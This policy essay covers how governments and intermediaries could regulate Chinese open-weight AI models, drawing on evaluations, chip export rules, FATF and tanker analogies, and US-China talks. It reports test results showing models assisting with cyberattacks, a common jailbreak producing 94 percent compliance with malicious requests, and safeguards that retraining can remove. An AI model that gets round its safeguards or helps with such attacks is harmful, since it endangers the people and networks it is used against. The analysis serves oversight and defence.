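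South Korea's dealings with DeepSeek in 2025 show the difference between a product and a model's weights. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app there after the privacy regulator raised concerns about how it handled personal data, and it restored them in late April after making changes. During those two months, South Koreans could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves.

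### Binding the intermediaries

Each intermediary controls a different part of how people get and use a model:

- A cloud host that serves the model can check customers, filter requests and cut off abusers.
- A repository, a website that stores models for download, can ask for test results before it lists a model. If it removes one, users can look for a copy elsewhere. Alibaba runs a large repository in China.
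- An app store can remove a chatbot's app, but not its website or weights.
- A business customer can refuse untested models. This protects its own systems but does nothing about criminals who use the same model to attack them.
- A public buyer can ban a model from its own offices and contracts.

The US government has considered several of these options. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed using the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and security agencies considered an official warning against Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the department had not put Chinese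 open-weight developers on the list over claims that they copied American models. It describes procurement bans as one of the narrower measures taken instead.

Liability would give a host a reason to be careful, but it could also make the host drop the model. Suppose a host earns $5 million a year from a Chinese model and faces a 1 percent yearly chance of paying $1 billion for an attack carried out with it. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so the host would stop offering the model. If filters and customer checks costing $2 million a year reduced the chance to 0.1 percent, the total cost would fall to $3 million and the host could keep offering the model with better protection. But if the same measures only halved the chance, the total cost would be $7 million, so the host would still drop the model, and some of its customers would run private copies without filters.

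A host also cannot honestly guarantee that a model it did not train has no hidden flaws. A more sensible rule would make hosts liable for neglecting the precautions they control, such as checking customers and responding to warnings.

### A Chinese model on a domestic cloud

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good test case. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model before then and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from assisting with attacks or helping to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). A host that offers K3 would therefore have to supply most of the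 protection itself.

Suppose an American cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to the model. The table divides up the requirements a security standard might contain.

| Requirement | Can the host meet it? | Could Moonshot have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check who the customers are | Yes | Only for its own service |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only for its own service |
| Keep logs and report incidents | Yes | Only for its own service |
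| Test the model for unauthorized access | Yes, but only before its own launch | Yes, before anyone had the weights |
| Train the model to refuse attacks | Partly, for the copy it serves | Yes, though others can undo it |
| Show that nobody planted a hidden flaw during training | No, it can only look for signs of one | Partly, with training records |
| Delay publication, or give defenders early access | No | Yes |
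| Withdraw every copy | No | Not after publication |

The host could apply the 299-run test from the draft clause on unauthorized access, with its own filters on and off, and refuse to offer K3 if the model failed. That would protect the host's customers and the people they might attack through its service. It would not affect anyone who had downloaded the model.

What a host can monitor and filter also depends on the service it sells. If the host runs the model and customers send it requests, the host's filters keep working even after a customer has retrained the model. Ansari distinguishes controls inside a model, which retraining can remove, from controls on the surrounding platform, which can survive. But if a customer rents bare machines and loads K3 onto them, the host may see little more than who is paying and how much computing power they use. Because a host can't filter traffic it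 doesn't see, a standard should set separate duties for the two services.

### Why the American framework leaves open models out

The White House's unpublished framework of August 2026 apparently does not apply to open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed at White House meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source. The framework also reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

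The main reason for the exclusion is that the framework relies on developers who want to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to give American agencies an unreleased model. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was never suited to these companies' models. Open models also have advantages. Hospitals can run them without sending patient data to anyone, and safety researchers can study them in ways closed models do not allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears domination by a few closed developers more than it fears Chinese competition.

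Hoefer's argument explains why the framework would not reach Moonshot, but not why it should leave out Nvidia, an American company that publishes weights and signed the September accord. Testing before release is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. The exclusion also creates a bad incentive, because a developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights. Critics add that burdens on closed American models could help Chinese open ones.

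Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. They could start with American developers, asking for a test before a model is published and keeping the reported promise not to restrict open models afterward.

### How much time a rule on closed models buys

If a standard covers only closed models, its protection lasts until an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

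The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. The other kind was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than another model released seven months before it, so its lag on long attacks was probably greater than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

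Suppose a developer launches a closed model on 1 March with filters that block cyberattacks. If open-weight models stay about four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could run a model of similar ability without those filters at some point between July and October. A rule that binds only closed models may therefore delay the wide availability of such a model by about that long. Defenders can use that time to fix their software, and partners who get the closed model a month before launch have five to eight months.

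A standard could also change the gap itself. If a longer review delays closed models by a month without slowing open ones, the gap shrinks by a month. But some Chinese developers may be learning from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in October that it had detected industrial-scale attempts to do this. Requirements that make distillation or the theft of weights harder could therefore slow open models too.

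The estimate covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons, for example. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. K3 has already gone further than the models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the simulated network attack, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 finished it in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no human defenders.

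Open models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and the closed model it matched cost $12.50. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

### What oil tankers suggest

*Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, describes how governments without a common authority spread standards for oil tankers to one another. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance, then pump the oily water back into the sea. Treaties from 1954 onward limited these discharges but mostly left prosecution to the country where the ship was registered. Patrols rarely caught ships discharging, and some of those countries had little interest in prosecuting.

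The MARPOL agreements of 1973 and 1978 required many tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had them, and the port could detain a ship that did not, wherever it was registered. Barrett emphasizes that as more ports required the tanks, owners had more reason to install them, and as more ships had them, other countries lost less trade by requiring them too.

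The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that well over 90 percent of large tankers had the required equipment by the end of 1991. Separate tanks take up space that could hold cargo, so owners probably would not have installed them without the rule. A limit on oil discharges would have let owners choose cheaper methods, but governments accepted the higher cost to get a rule they could enforce.

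Countries could set conditions on access to their AI markets, much as they do for ships entering their ports. Several countries could agree to bar cloud hosts and app stores from selling a powerful model unless it had a test report from a recognized laboratory and a digital fingerprint identifying the tested version. A Chinese developer that wanted customers in Europe, India and Japan would then have good reason to get the report, especially if all three accepted the same one. The report would become more valuable to developers as more countries joined the agreement.

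The comparison with shipping fails in two ways. An inspector can look inside a ship but cannot tell from a finished model how well a developer in Beijing protected the weights. A model can also spread through downloads even if no host accepts it, whereas a tanker cannot deliver its oil if every port turns it away.

Computing power is easier to stop at a border because it needs physical chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that American suppliers would need a license to sell advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Data centers also have to find out who owns their customers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of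 China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk points out that the department's lawyers decided years ago that it lacked this authority over computing power abroad. He expects the rule's effect to depend on enforcement (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

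The rule could support a security standard if the government granted licenses to Chinese developers that tested their models before publishing the weights. Its current purpose is to keep computing power from China altogether, and a developer that expects to be refused a license whatever it does gains nothing by complying with the standard.

### Peer reviews and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on governments instead of companies. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has no power to fine anyone. It works in four steps:

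1. Members agree on a set of recommendations, now 40, such as requiring banks to identify their customers.
2. Experts from other countries visit and judge both a country's laws and how well they work.
3. The FATF publishes the report and gives a country with serious weaknesses time to fix them.
4. If the country does not do enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list", or on a blacklist in the worst cases.

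Banks and investors do most of the enforcing, because they treat business with listed countries as riskier. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Part of that fall may reflect problems investors already knew about, since countries are not listed at random. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism.

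Passing a law is easier than changing practice. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies. International rules call for such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from international lists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

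An AI version of FATF would send reviewers to check whether a government makes its developers test models, protect weights and report incidents. Cloud hosts and insurers could then demand extra checks on models from a listed country. The reviewers would first need an agreed standard, which does not exist. They would also have to be willing to list a great power. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Since most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, a list that left out both countries would miss the main risk.

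Lists would probably work better on countries in between, such as those whose data centers rent computing power to foreign developers. Malaysia and Singapore have much more to lose from a bad rating than China does, and they could require their data centers to check customers.

A rough version of the review already exists in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. The report used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and the same was true of governing data, supply chains and open-source models. The report says its results are not a ranking, so they put little pressure on any government.

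### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have made few safety promises that an outsider could check. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments did not require a company to say which risks would make it hold a model back. Z.ai had accepted that requirement in Seoul but missed the deadline for meeting it.

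Staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which calls for tests before deployment and for ways to verify companies' promises. Their participation shows some interest in the subject, but the report doesn't represent the companies' positions or commit them to anything.

Chinese developers also face binding rules at home. Public chatbots generally need a security assessment and registration, although much of the assessment concerns political and illegal content. A newer proposal could affect the rest of the world more. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the draft rules, which would restrict exports of some of the most advanced models. The proposed criteria include training with 10²⁶ calculations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's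 top ten. The restrictions would not cover online access to many AI services, but developers might need permission to publish the weights of their strongest models.

Beijing could therefore stop a Chinese model's weights from leaving China, which no foreign government can do. It seems to want to protect Chinese technology, so it might approve a dangerous model that had no commercial secrets left to protect. The consultation was due to end on 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

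### Testing without the developer's consent

A government does not need an agreement to test a model it can buy or download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The joint assessment of K3 followed in July 2026.

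CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so Chinese developers can question its choice of tests. But anyone with the equipment can repeat those tests on an open-weight model, while repeating them is harder on a closed model that its developer keeps updating.

These evaluations can help hosts and buyers decide what to avoid, but they come too late to change the original release. The 11 days between K3's launch and the planned publication of its weights were long enough for a preliminary test. If Moonshot had agreed to wait for the results, it could have fixed some of the problems. Asking a foreign company to promise a month's notice before publishing weights would be a modest request, and the company might accept it more readily than a right to inspect its offices.

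### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Only a foreign state's own government can make promises on its behalf. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's statement the next day was very similar, but used "AI" where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November.

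Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, how the two countries would apply them or when negotiations would take place. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

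So far the two governments have a channel and a plan to talk, but they have published no security requirement for any developer. The new chip rule, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, will not make the talks easier, since China's foreign ministry said the rule violated earlier understandings between the two countries. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

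The incident channel is the most promising part because each side can benefit without trusting the other much. If an American company's agents break into a Chinese bank by accident, Washington will want Beijing to know that it was not a military attack. The two governments could also promise to give notice through the channel before a company publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. Each could check that the other kept this promise by watching what appears online, without sending inspectors to the other's laboratories. They could not use this method to check what each other's militaries build for themselves.
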